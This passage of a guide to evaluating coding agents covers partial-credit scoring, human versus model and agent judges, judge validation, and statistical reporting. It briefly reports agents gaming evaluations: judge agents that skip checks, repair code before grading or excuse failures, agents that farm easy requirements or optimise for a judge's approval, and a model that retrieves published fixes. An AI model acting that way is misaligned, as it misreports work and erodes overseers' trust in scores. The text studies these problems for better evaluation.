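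The three systems solved nearly the same number of tasks, but the requirement scores show that MetaGPT was much further from finishing than the other two. It also lost about 70% of its credit when dependencies counted, while the others lost about a third. One likely reason is that it saved an average of only 0.42 code files per task. It must have left no code file on many tasks, and so failed early requirements like R0 that need code in a particular place.

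GPT-Pilot and OpenHands are harder to separate. Their dependent scores differ by about one requirement, so the finer scale doesn't establish which is better.

These systems date from 2024, and newer DevAI scores are scarce. *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) still uses the same three systems. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent score of 64.0% and a dependent score of 61.9% for a system that revises its programs over three rounds. A judge model checks each version against the requirements, and the system uses its comments to make the next revision.

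The paper compares the 61.9% with 39.9% for the best earlier system, GPT-Pilot. An automatic judge gave the 39.9%, which is 11 points above the score the human experts agreed on, so the improvement is hard to compare with the table. The new system also optimised its programs for a judge's approval, which may have raised its score. But it wrote its code with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, so today's best agents might do considerably better.

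The small gap between the two scores suggests that few early failures took away credit for later work. Even so, the system solved only one of the 55 tasks, down from two before the revisions. That difference is too small to show that the revisions did harm, but the result confirms that an agent can meet many more requirements without finishing more tasks.

### Testing later steps after an early failure

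A dependent score of zero for a later requirement doesn't show whether the agent could have met it with a sound starting point. To find out, an evaluator can supply correct input for each stage. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Large Language Models to Tackle the Full Software Development Lifecycle*, did this for 22 software projects. They call the benchmark DevEval, but other papers, including *Web-Bench* (2025), call it DevBench. It scores five stages:

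| Stage | Measure |
|---|---|
| Software design | A language model's assessment of the diagrams and file layout |
| Environment setup | Share of example programs that run |
| Implementation | Share of the reference tests that the code passes |
| Acceptance testing | Whether the model's tests predict the output of the reference program correctly |
| Unit testing | The same for individual parts of the program, plus the share of its code that the tests run |

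Every stage after the first starts from a human-approved design, so a bad design doesn't lower the implementation score. GPT-4-Turbo, the best model tested, scored less than 10% on implementation. The five scores measure different things, so their average would be hard to interpret. Separate scores are more useful to a developer who wants to know which stage to improve.

Giving agents correct inputs also removes a real difficulty, because agents normally have to build on their own mistakes. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the development of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each a group of related changes that may depend on earlier ones. Agents scored over 80% when they started each milestone from the project's real code, but at most 38% when they had to continue from their own. On the library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from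 93.2% to 21.1%.

Another option is to help the agent past the failure. In the experiment by Rontogiannis and colleagues, a second model that could see the reference solution gave hints about failed requirements. All the models improved most on requirements about datasets and the software environment. But one published hint names the dataset, the configuration and the function to call, which is close to giving the answer. Meeting a requirement after such a hint is weak evidence of skill at that step, although the hint lets the evaluator test later steps.

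### Why the share of tests passed can mislead

If partial credit is the share of a benchmark's tests that pass, an agent can get a very high score on a repository task without doing anything. Suppose a task has 4 new tests for the requested feature and 200 regression tests that already pass. An unchanged repository passes 200 of the 204 tests, or 98%.

On SWE-Milestone, which averages about 17 new tests and 6,218 regression tests per milestone, an unchanged repository would pass 99.7%. Deng, Chen and colleagues therefore score new features and damage separately:

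recall = new tests fixed / new tests required

precision = (new tests fixed + 1) / (new tests fixed + old tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The added 1 prevents a division by zero when the agent changes nothing. The last formula is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. Applied to the example with 204 tests, it gives:

| What the agent did | Share of tests passed | Recall | Precision | Score |
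|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fixed 2 new tests, broke none | 99.0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Fixed all 4, broke 8 old tests | 96.1% | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Fixed all 4, broke none | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By the share of tests passed, the third agent did worse than one that did nothing, although it built the whole feature.

Recall and precision are also informative separately. As agents worked through a project, their recall kept rising but their precision levelled off, so they could still add features but increasingly broke existing ones.

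This score still counts tests, which are not independent of each other. If one wrong import breaks all 200 old tests in the example, the third agent's precision falls to about 0.02 and its score to 0.05, although the repair may take only a minute. The evaluator can avoid this problem by grouping tests by the feature they check and counting each feature as one requirement, whether it has 3 tests or 300. Grouping the tests takes extra work, and counting features equally may underweight a feature that has many tests because it is more important.

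### Choosing weights

When every requirement on a list counts equally, the way someone divides the work affects the score. Splitting one requirement into five gives that part of the work five times as much influence. In SWE-Recreation, 26 of the 36 requirements for the planning tool Trello concern automation, such as rules that move cards. Automation and recurring tasks had the lowest average credit of all the website functions, at 0.058, so Trello's low score results largely from what the annotators chose to include.

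PaperBench reduces this effect by arranging requirements in a tree. The judge marks only the smallest requirements, each as met or not met. Each larger requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the top one is the overall score. Suppose data preparation has a weight of 1 and contains four small requirements, all met. The experiments have a weight of 3 and contain two, one of which is met. The score is (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.625, while a plain count would give 5/6, or 0.83. Splitting data preparation into ten parts would not increase its weight in the score.

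The weights are meant to reflect importance, which may differ from difficulty. Someone has to choose them, so it is worth checking whether the ranking of agents changes with equal weights.

PaperBench also gives separate credit for code that looks correct, code that runs and results that match the paper. Starace and colleagues included the first two so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. But scores on a cheaper, code-only version correlated only weakly with full scores (0.48 for OpenAI's o1), so checking the code alone is a poor substitute for checking the results. The best agent in the original study, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on the full version.

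Tasks need weights too. If an agent meets 9 of 10 requirements on one task and 0 of 2 on another, pooling all the requirements gives 75%, while averaging the two tasks gives 45%. DevAI's percentages appear to be pooled. PaperBench's trees range from 94 to 2,551 entries, but it averages over papers, so the largest tree doesn't dominate the result.

### Credit for half-finished features

A requirement can also be partly met. SWE-Recreation gives 1 point for full behaviour, 0.5 for partial behaviour, 0.25 for a placeholder and 0 for a broken feature, then averages the points. Xu, Yu and colleagues tested five systems once each on 42 of the applications:

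| Model | Full | Partial | Placeholder | Broken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.9% | 52.2% | 15.9% | 9.0% | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 18.9% | 45.9% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 0.472 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.5% | 39.4% | 11.7% | 35.3% | 0.362 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 13.4% | 30.7% | 25.8% | 30.2% | 0.352 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.2% | 34.3% | 21.1% | 39.3% | 0.277 |

Kimi K3 scored 0.530 but fully reproduced less than a quarter of the requirements. About half of its score came from requirements it reproduced only partially, so the score doesn't mean that it rebuilt about half of each application.

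The credit for placeholders is hard to justify, because the paper counts them as nonfunctional. The amount of credit also affects the ranking, since GPT-6-Sol would move just ahead of GLM-5.3-Flash if a placeholder earned a third of a point instead of a quarter. Their difference of 0.01 is probably not meaningful with one run per application. Kimi and DeepSeek lead under either rule.

The shares in the table are more informative than the combined score, and readers can apply their own credit values to them. An evaluator can avoid choosing credit values by splitting a half-finished feature into smaller requirements and marking each as met or not met. For example, "The user can filter the list and edit an entry" becomes one requirement for filtering and another for editing.

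### Whether unfinished software should get any credit

Partial credit can make unusable software look nearly finished. An online shop that shows products, fills a basket and sends receipts but can't take payments might meet 90% of its requirements, yet its owner can't sell anything. Partial credit also lets an agent collect points from easy requirements while avoiding the hard one. This weakness matters more if the score is used as a training reward.

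Some benchmarks therefore give credit only for complete work. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), which tests app development, counts a task with several requirements as complete only if the app passes the checks for all of them. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to 100 tasks based on freelance jobs that paid at least $4,000 each. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing all the acceptance tests on 67% of the tasks. In a separate test, where agents answered questions about what the client wanted and could earn half points, the same model scored 87.5%. Partial credit seems reasonable for those questions because an incomplete answer still shows some understanding, whereas a client who has paid for working software may have little use for software that is only mostly finished.

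An all-or-nothing solve rate depends heavily on how many requirements each task has. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it completes 77% of tasks with 5 requirements but only 25% of tasks with 27, the average number per application in SWE-Recreation. Real failures tend to occur together, so the drop would probably be smaller. Even so, solve rates are not directly comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of requirements per task.

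Evaluators can report both the full-completion rate and the score with partial credit. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) reports both for TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work. Its agent completed 30.86% of tasks in full and scored 40.18% with partial credit. An older system, OWL, scored 4.00% and 11.04%. Partial credit almost tripled OWL's score but raised the newer agent's by less than a third, so a much larger share of OWL's partial-credit score came from tasks it didn't finish.

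Different agents can also come first on the two measures. On SWE-Milestone, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands had the highest score with partial credit (38.0%) but fully resolved only 8.5% of milestones. Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI had the highest resolve rate (13.4%) but scored only 24.3% with partial credit. Each came seventh of 15 on the other measure. The gap in resolve rates is only about five milestones, so it is weak evidence that Gemini is better at finishing work. A team that plans to complete the agent's work itself still has reason to prefer Claude, but one that needs finished milestones should test both on more tasks.

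FrontierCode's rule that failing a blocker means a score of zero is a compromise. In the shop example, payment would be a blocker and the wording of receipts would not. The evaluator should choose the blockers before seeing any agent's results, because reclassifying one requirement can change a score from 90% to zero.

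## Choosing who or what judges the requirements

A test can't show whether every requirement is met. One DevAI task asks for a program that recognises emotions in recorded speech and saves its accuracy in a particular text file. A test can confirm that the file exists and contains a number. A language model that reads only the code can find the line that writes the file, but can't tell whether that line ever ran. An agent with access to the project can open the file and read the number. A person may also notice that the program calculated the number from made-up data.

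| Judge | Suited to | Typical mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Behaviour with a known correct result | Rejecting valid work that differs from what the test expects, accepting faults it doesn't cover | Expensive to write, cheap to rerun |
| People | Anything they have time to inspect | Overlooking evidence, applying different standards | 16.5 to 22 hours per expert on DevAI |
| Model that reads the output | Requirements visible in the text it receives | Missing finished work, trusting code that never ran | $30 and 11 minutes on DevAI |
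| Agent that inspects the files | Requirements that depend on several files, logs or a running program | Skipping checks, excusing faults | $31 and 2 hours on DevAI |

Tests give the same result every time, so it makes sense to use them wherever they can check a requirement fairly. Choosing among the other three is harder.

### How far experts agree

The three experts who judged the DevAI results for Zhuge and colleagues also co-wrote the paper. They first worked separately with minimal instructions, and each pair disagreed on about 10 to 30% of the verdicts.

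Some of this disagreement arose because the experts, as they explained afterwards, had followed different rules for unclear cases. One wanted to see the code run and, if necessary, worked out how to start it. Another judged the code only by reading it. Agreeing on these rules in advance would probably have removed some of the disagreement with little effort.

Measured against the consensus they reached afterwards, the experts' individual error rates on GPT-Pilot were 9.0%, 12.6% and 23.8%. A majority vote of their original verdicts was wrong on only 6.0%. If three judges each err independently with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability

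3e²(1 − e) + e³

The experts' average error rate on GPT-Pilot was 15.1%, for which the formula gives 6.2%, close to the actual result.

The true error rates may be higher, because the same three people produced the consensus and treated any verdict they had all reached separately as correct. A mistake all three made would therefore count as correct for each of them and for the majority.

### How an agent judges a requirement

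Zhuge and colleagues' Agent-as-a-Judge collects evidence about one requirement at a time and then marks it as satisfied or unsatisfied, with a short reason. The team added its parts one by one and measured agreement with the experts' consensus on OpenHands' work:

| Part added | What it does | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Gives a verdict on the requirement | 65.0% |
| Map | Lists the project's files and how they depend on each other | 76.0% |
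| Read | Opens code, images, documents and other files | 82.2% |
| Locate | Picks out the files that the requirement refers to | 90.4% |
| Retrieve | Finds the relevant steps and error messages in the trajectory | 90.2% |

Retrieval didn't help here, but on GPT-Pilot's work it raised agreement from 83.9% to 86.6%. Long trajectories have to be cut to fit into the model's input, and cutting the beginning worked better than cutting the end, which contains the latest information about whether the files work.

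Three other parts lowered agreement, so the team left them out. Text search brought in irrelevant code. A planning part, which chose the judge's next actions, made the evidence less consistent. A memory of earlier verdicts let one mistake influence later decisions. Search might still be useful in large repositories, since the DevAI projects had only a few hundred lines of code.

None of the eight parts runs the project, so the judge relies on the files and, if available, the record of what happened when the coding agent ran them. The team also chose the parts based on their results on the same outputs, so agreement might be somewhat lower on new projects.

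### Agreement with the experts

The comparison judge was a language model without these parts for gathering evidence. This table gives each judge's agreement with the consensus, with and without the coding agent's trajectory:

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no trajectory | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Model, with trajectory | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Agent, no trajectory | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
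| Agent, with trajectory | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Average single expert | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority of the three experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

When given the trajectory, the agent judge agreed with the consensus more often than the average expert did. The comparison slightly favours the experts, because each of them helped form the consensus. The agent judge did worse than a majority vote on all three systems, so these results support using it in place of one expert but not a panel.

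Its largest published error was the dependent score of 39.9% for GPT-Pilot from the previous section, which is 10.9 points too high. The judge had no trajectory in that test, and it also counted three tasks as solved instead of one. GPT-Pilot's frequent use of placeholder paths for its data may be one reason, because code with such paths can appear to work when the judge has no record of what happened when the code ran. With the trajectory, the error in the dependent score shrank to 1.6 points, but the judge still counted three tasks as solved.

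Errors like this can change a comparison between agents. The experts gave GPT-Pilot and OpenHands almost the same dependent score, but the agent judge without trajectories put GPT-Pilot 13 points ahead. The model judge without trajectories did worse. It judged that MetaGPT met the most requirements of the three systems (19.4%), although the experts found that MetaGPT met only about half as many as either of the others.

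### Why agreement can mislead

MetaGPT met only 22.1% of the requirements, so a judge that rejected everything would agree with the experts on 77.9% of them. The model judge's 84.2% is therefore much less impressive than it looks. Zhuge and colleagues make this point themselves and recommend looking at precision and recall:

precision = requirements correctly marked as met / all requirements the judge marked as met

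recall = requirements correctly marked as met / all requirements that were met

The paper plots precision and recall as curves, but an evaluator can also calculate single values from its published percentages, which fit a total of 366 verdicts per system:

correct "met" verdicts = (agreements + met according to experts + met according to judge − all verdicts) / 2

For the agent judge on OpenHands without the trajectory, this gives (331 + 157 + 156 − 366) / 2 = 139. Precision is then 139/156 and recall 139/157, both about 89%. The same calculation gives these results for judges without trajectories:

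| Judge | System | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | MetaGPT | 77.9% | undefined | 0% |
| Model | MetaGPT | 84.2% | 66% | 58% |
| Agent | MetaGPT | 88.5% | 71% | 81% |
| Rejects everything | OpenHands | 57.1% | undefined | 0% |
| Model | OpenHands | 60.4% | 64% | 17% |
| Agent | OpenHands | 90.4% | 89% | 89% |

The model judge missed more than four fifths of the requirements that OpenHands had met. The agent judge had similar agreement rates on the two systems, but about three in ten of the requirements it credited to MetaGPT had not been met, compared with one in ten for OpenHands.

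An accurate total score can also hide many wrong verdicts. When given the trajectory, the model judge rated 43.2% of the requirements as met by OpenHands, almost exactly the experts' 42.9%. But 107 of its 366 verdicts were wrong. It marked 54 unmet requirements as met and 53 met requirements as unmet, so the errors nearly cancelled out. A developer who used those verdicts to decide what to fix would often work on requirements that were already met and overlook others that were not.

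### What the judges cost

Zhuge and colleagues report that the agent judge cost $30.58 and took about two hours, while the three experts needed 86.5 hours. At $15 an hour, the experts' time would cost $1,297.50, so the judge cost about 2.4% as much.

The $15 hourly rate, which the paper calls a minimum wage, is too low for AI experts. At $60 an hour, the experts would cost $5,190 and the saving would be larger. However, the total includes three experts' work and 28.5 hours of discussion, which produced a more reliable result than the agent judge can. A single expert, whose accuracy is similar to the judge's, took 16.5 to 22 hours, which would cost about $250 to $330 at $15 an hour. The judge cost roughly a tenth of that.

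The $30.58 also leaves out the cost of checking the judge. The team could report the judge's accuracy only because it had already paid for the experts' verdicts. An evaluator who runs the same benchmark many times can spread this cost across the runs, but for a single small evaluation, having people judge everything may be cheaper.

The agent judge cost only slightly more than the model judge ($29.63), which received more text because it could not select the relevant parts. The agent judge's main practical disadvantage was that it was slower than the model judge, which finished in 11 minutes.

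### Judges on other kinds of work

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent judges on 155 tasks and 516 recorded runs. Sixty-one tasks concern web research, 42 concern files and databases, and 52 concern office documents. None involves repairing a repository, so the results are only indirect evidence about judging coding agents. For the file, database and document tasks, the benchmark replays each run's actions so that the judge can inspect the final state directly.

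Scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. Access to tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5 mini's 72.4 with them, despite the paper's claim that its agent judges consistently beat the best models without tools. Tools clearly help a given model, but a weaker model with tools doesn't always beat a stronger one without them. More reasoning didn't reliably raise scores, since GPT-5 mini with tools scored 76.0 at medium effort and 73.8 at high effort.

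F1 should also be compared with the score of a judge that accepts every run. If half the runs succeeded, that judge has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67. The researchers aimed for a balance of successful and failed runs in the file and database tasks. GPT-5 mini with tools and low effort scored 67.5 on the file tasks and 67.3 on the database tasks, so F1 alone doesn't show that it did better than accepting everything. With the same even split, a judge with a precision and recall of 67% each would get about the same F1 but misjudge about a third of the runs instead of half, which is a reason to report precision and recall separately.

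*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge agent on requests that real users had made to coding agents. The judge reads the code, uses the finished program and grades it from 0 to 2 on 11 aspects, such as whether it runs, whether it does what the user asked and how readable the code is. The researchers compared the judge's grades with human grades on 56 finished projects.

The judge agreed with the human reference 93.0% of the time on whether an aspect was at least partly adequate (a grade above 0), about the same as individual human graders (92.9%). On the full scale, its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged only 0.17, compared with 0.54 for the human graders. Part of that gap arises because the person who set the reference had seen both graders' scores. It is fairer to compare the graders directly with each other. Kappa averaged 0.34 between the two human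 graders and 0.14 between the judge and each of them.

For robustness, the judge's kappa was 0, although its grade was never more than one point from the reference. A judge that gave every project the same middle grade would get this result. The judge nearly matched the human graders on architecture (0.39 against 0.40), but was far behind on whether the code ran (0.29 against 0.76). These results suggest that the judge can help screen out inadequate work, but that its finer grades are unreliable for most aspects. Even the screening result may be overstated, because the researchers appear to have refined the judge's instructions on the same projects.

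### Checking a judge against hidden tests

Where a project has good tests that the judge can't see, comparing the judge's scores with the test results takes less work than collecting human verdicts. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, did this for 104 tasks in which an agent writes a complete software library from a description. An agent judge turned the description into a checklist, checked each item, and gave both a checklist pass rate and an overall score. The researchers then compared these scores with the results of the library's original tests for up to four solutions per task.

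The best judge, based on Claude Opus 4.7, chose the solution with the highest test score on 70.4% of tasks. On average, its choice passed 5.2 percentage points fewer tests than the best available solution. It was worse at judging whether a solution was good enough. Solutions it scored at 8 or above, the intended pass mark, passed only 61.5% of the hidden tests on average. Some of the failed tests may have been unfair, but probably too few to explain such a low figure.

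The researchers read the judge's work to find out what had gone wrong, and changed its instructions to address one problem at a time:

- The judge often read the code without running it, or wrote only a few simple tests.
- It tested individual functions but not the whole program, so a library that failed on import could still score well.
- It sometimes repaired the code before judging it, ran the tests that the coding agent had written, or explained away a failure as an acceptable alternative.
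- It read large parts of the project that it didn't need.

With Qwen-Plus as the judge, the changes raised the share of correct choices from 57.9% to 67.4%, but the average loss from wrong choices did not improve (8.6 points before and 8.9 after). An even more detailed set of rules lowered the share to 59.6%, apparently because the model had trouble following so many instructions.

The researchers prefer the overall score to the checklist pass rate because, they say, it consistently tracks the tests better, but their results are less clear. The pass rate correlated more strongly with the tests under the three earliest sets of instructions, and the overall score did so only under the last two. With the fourth set, which the researchers adopted, the overall score was better for all four models they compared. The difference for Claude Opus 4.7 was small (0.71 against 0.66), so an evaluator who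 wants to know which requirements failed loses little by using the checklist.

A judge may also rank agents well while making poor individual decisions. In another experiment in *The Verification Horizon*, judge models used screenshots, source code and a checklist to score web pages built by eight models. Their rankings correlated strongly with the human ranking (0.81 to 0.91), but they matched the human preference in only 34 to 41% of comparisons between two pages. Guessing would match about a third of the time if a tie counts as a third possible answer. Averaging over hundreds of tasks can produce a sensible ranking even when individual verdicts are unreliable.

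### Validating a judge on a labelled sample

An evaluator can use the following procedure before relying on an automatic judge. It assumes that each requirement is either met or not met.

1. Write down the rules for unclear cases. They should cover at least whether the code must run, whether made-up data is acceptable, what happens if a file is in the wrong place, and whether a requirement can pass when an earlier one has failed.

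2. Run the judge on all the requirements, then draw a random sample of those it marked as met and another of those it marked as not met. Include every agent in the comparison and spread the samples over many tasks, because verdicts on the same project tend to be right or wrong together.

3. Have two people label the sample separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and note the evidence for each label. A third person settles the disagreements. Keep the original labels, because the rate at which the two people disagreed gives an idea of how much agreement to expect from the judge.

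4. Use half of the labelled tasks to improve the judge's instructions and keep the other half for the final measurement. Change only the judge's instructions at this stage, not the requirements or the human labels. Stop adding rules when they no longer help.

5. Calculate precision and recall, and correct the score with the same formula as for wrong test verdicts. Suppose the judge marks 400 of 1,000 requirements as met. In the half kept for measurement, people confirm 90 of 100 "met" verdicts and find that 8 of 100 "not met" verdicts are wrong. About 400 × 0.90 + 600 × 0.08 = 408 requirements are then really met. Precision is 90%, recall is 360/408 = 88%, and the corrected score is 40.8%, with a sampling error of about four points either way.

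6. Repeat the calculation for each agent. If the judge is much more generous to one of them, its uncorrected scores can't support a ranking. Break the errors down by type of requirement too, and send the types on which the judge does badly to people or tests.

7. Give the judge some deliberately bad projects, such as one with the right file names but empty functions, one that saves invented results, and one that fails on start-up. Let it work on a copy, and compare the files afterwards to make sure it hasn't repaired anything.

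8. Run the judge three times on part of the sample. Frequent changes of verdict are a sign that it is unreliable, but a stable verdict can still be wrong every time. Label a new sample whenever the judge's model or instructions change, or when the coding agents become much better than those in the original sample.

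## Reporting the scores and using them in training

Every score described so far comes from a limited number of tasks, and other tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. A report should state the likely size of that difference next to each score. For a pass rate p on n tasks, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives these formulas:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

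95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

If an agent passes 70% of 500 tasks, its pass rate has a standard error of about 2 points and a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 74%. With the same pass rate on HumanEval's 164 problems, the interval would be 63% to 77%.

The formulas treat the tasks as independent random draws from a larger population. But SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 projects, and an agent that struggles with one task from a project may well struggle with others. Miller gives a standard error for grouped tasks, which was three times as large as the simple standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) also point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that more attempts at the same tasks can't correct an unrepresentative mix. An interval from SWE-bench therefore doesn't cover an agent's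 performance on, for example, a bank's Java code.

### How much a score changes between runs

An agent's score can also vary between runs on the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, each at two temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

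The scores varied even at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly. In two such runs on a Django task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In one run the model searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

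Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably, and 36 for a 1-point improvement. These numbers account only for variation between runs on the same 500 tasks. More runs don't remove the uncertainty about how the agent would perform on other tasks.

Miller illustrates the limit with a benchmark whose tasks are spread evenly from a 0% to a 100% chance of success. Running each task four times instead of once halves the variance, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it. With 500 such tasks, four runs reduce the margin from 4.4 points to 3.1, and more runs can't bring it below 2.5. The evaluator should calculate the margin from each task's average result, because treating four runs of 500 tasks as 2,000 separate tasks would give 2.2 points, which is too small.

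### Comparing two agents task by task

Overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether one agent is better than another, because both agents faced the same tasks. It is more accurate to compare their results on each task. Suppose a new agent and the current one each attempt 500 tasks once:

| | Current agent passes | Current agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **New agent passes** | 290 | 60 |
| **New agent fails** | 45 | 105 |

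The new agent scores 70% and the current one 67%. Only the 105 tasks on which they differ help to separate them. For pass or fail results, Miller's paired formula is almost the same as

z = (60 − 45) / √(60 + 45) = 1.46

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.14. If the agents were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven, so the 3-point lead is not significant. Its 95% interval runs from −1 to +7 points. Ignoring the pairing would widen the margin from 4 points to almost 6. With 105 differing tasks, the new agent would need a lead of 21 tasks, or 4.2 points.

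Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this example is fairly typical, because on most benchmarks the difference between two models has about the same standard error as a single score. If two agents score around 70% on SWE-bench Verified with one run each, a lead of less than about 4 points is therefore weak evidence that the leading agent is better.

Wang also found that variation between runs usually contributes more to this error than the choice of tasks. If run-to-run variation accounts for two thirds of the variance in the example, five runs of each agent would reduce the margin of error to 2.7 points, and the same 3-point lead would barely be significant. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that runs paired and grouped comparisons. Both kinds of comparison require the result for each task, so those results are worth publishing along with the total.

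### Success on every attempt

The pass@k estimator measures how often at least one of k attempts succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents in jobs such as customer service, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. For the earlier example of 3 successes in 10 attempts, with k = 2, pass^2 is 3/45 = 0.067. The pass@2 for the same attempts was 0.533, eight times as high.

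Two agents with the same pass rate can differ greatly in reliability. If one always solves the same half of the tasks, its pass^5 and pass@5 are both 50%. If the other has a 50% chance on every task, its pass^5 is 3% and its pass@5 is 97%.

Real agents fall between these extremes. With one scaffold in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only 0.5% in all five. Much of its success therefore came from tasks it solves almost every time.

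A team that needs each bug fixed once should look mainly at pass@1. pass^k matters more for recurring jobs that nobody supervises, such as a weekly update of a project's packages.

The names of these measures can be misleading. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, use "reliability@k" for the chance of at least one success rather than the chance that every attempt succeeds. They also warn against setting n to the number of tests instead of the number of attempts. That mistake gives an agent that passes 4 of 10 tests in a single attempt a "pass@5" of 0.976. They call the mistake current practice, but the implementation they analyse comes from their own framework.

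### The scaffold and the machine

The choice of scaffold can affect a score more than the choice of model. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in one of the two scaffolds Bjarnason and colleagues used and 34.9% in the other. Updates to a single scaffold can also change the results. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the scaffold Qwen Code with the same model, running each release twice on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

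The resolve rate varied between 23% and 39% with no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases reached the highest score. Ben Sghaier and colleagues rule out chance as the explanation because the two runs agreed on 87.7% of tasks. But disagreement on the other 12.3% gives each release's score a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The best and worst of 35 identical releases would then typically differ by about 10 points, so chance could account for much of the 16-point range.

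The rise in token use is much clearer. The average per task was over 70% higher in the latest releases than in the first nine. One release that changed the search tools and the handling of tool output used 52% more tokens than the previous day's release, with the same resolve rate of 26%. A report that names only the model would leave out the release that caused this increase.

Small changes to the instructions may also affect an agent's score. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with two system prompts that differed only in the name given to the agent. The share of problems solved at least once in five attempts was 98.8% with one name and 79.3% with the other. There were only ten problems, so the gap is about two problems.

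The computing resources available to an agent also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Raising the limits to as much as three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and did not clearly change the score. Above that level, the agent could use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large packages. On SWE-bench tasks, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

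Network access can make a larger difference. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer, ran SWE-bench Pro with most internet access blocked and the projects' later history hidden. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 19. Cursor had found that 63% of Opus's successful runs retrieved the published fix. Opus's score fell by much less, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without the fix.

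Evaluators should also state how many tasks they ran. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 model on 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems. A model that passes 70% of 477 tasks could pass anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% of all 500.

### An example report

The report below is for an invented agent that attempted 500 repair tasks from Java projects five times each.

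| Line | Result | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Versions of model and scaffold, 100 turns, 30 minutes, 8 GB of memory, no network, all 500 tasks run | Whether other scores are comparable |
| Pass rate | 70.0% ± 3.4 points | Whether the agent is worth a trial |
| Lead over the current agent | 3.0 ± 2.7 points on the same tasks | Whether to switch |
| All five attempts pass | 55% of tasks | Whether it can work unsupervised |
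| Audited errors | 8% of passes wrong, 15% of failures right, corrected pass rate 68.9% ± 5 points | How far to trust the tests |
| Reviewers' verdict | Would merge 45 of 100 passing patches and 35 of 50 human ones | How much review and rework to plan for |
| Stage of the 750 failed runs | Files not found 12%, functions missed 10%, wrong place edited 18%, right place but wrong patch 60% | Which part of the agent to improve |
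| Compile errors | 300 of 400 repaired after one message | Whether to improve its use of error messages |
| Requirements, on 40 larger tasks | 78% of 320 met, 9 tasks complete | Whether to give it whole features to build |
| Cost | $1.20 per run, $1.71 per passing run | Whether it is cheaper than the alternatives |

The corrected pass rate has a wider margin of error than the measured one because reviewers checked only 100 passes and 100 failures. The cost excludes human review, which may well cost more than $1.71 per patch.

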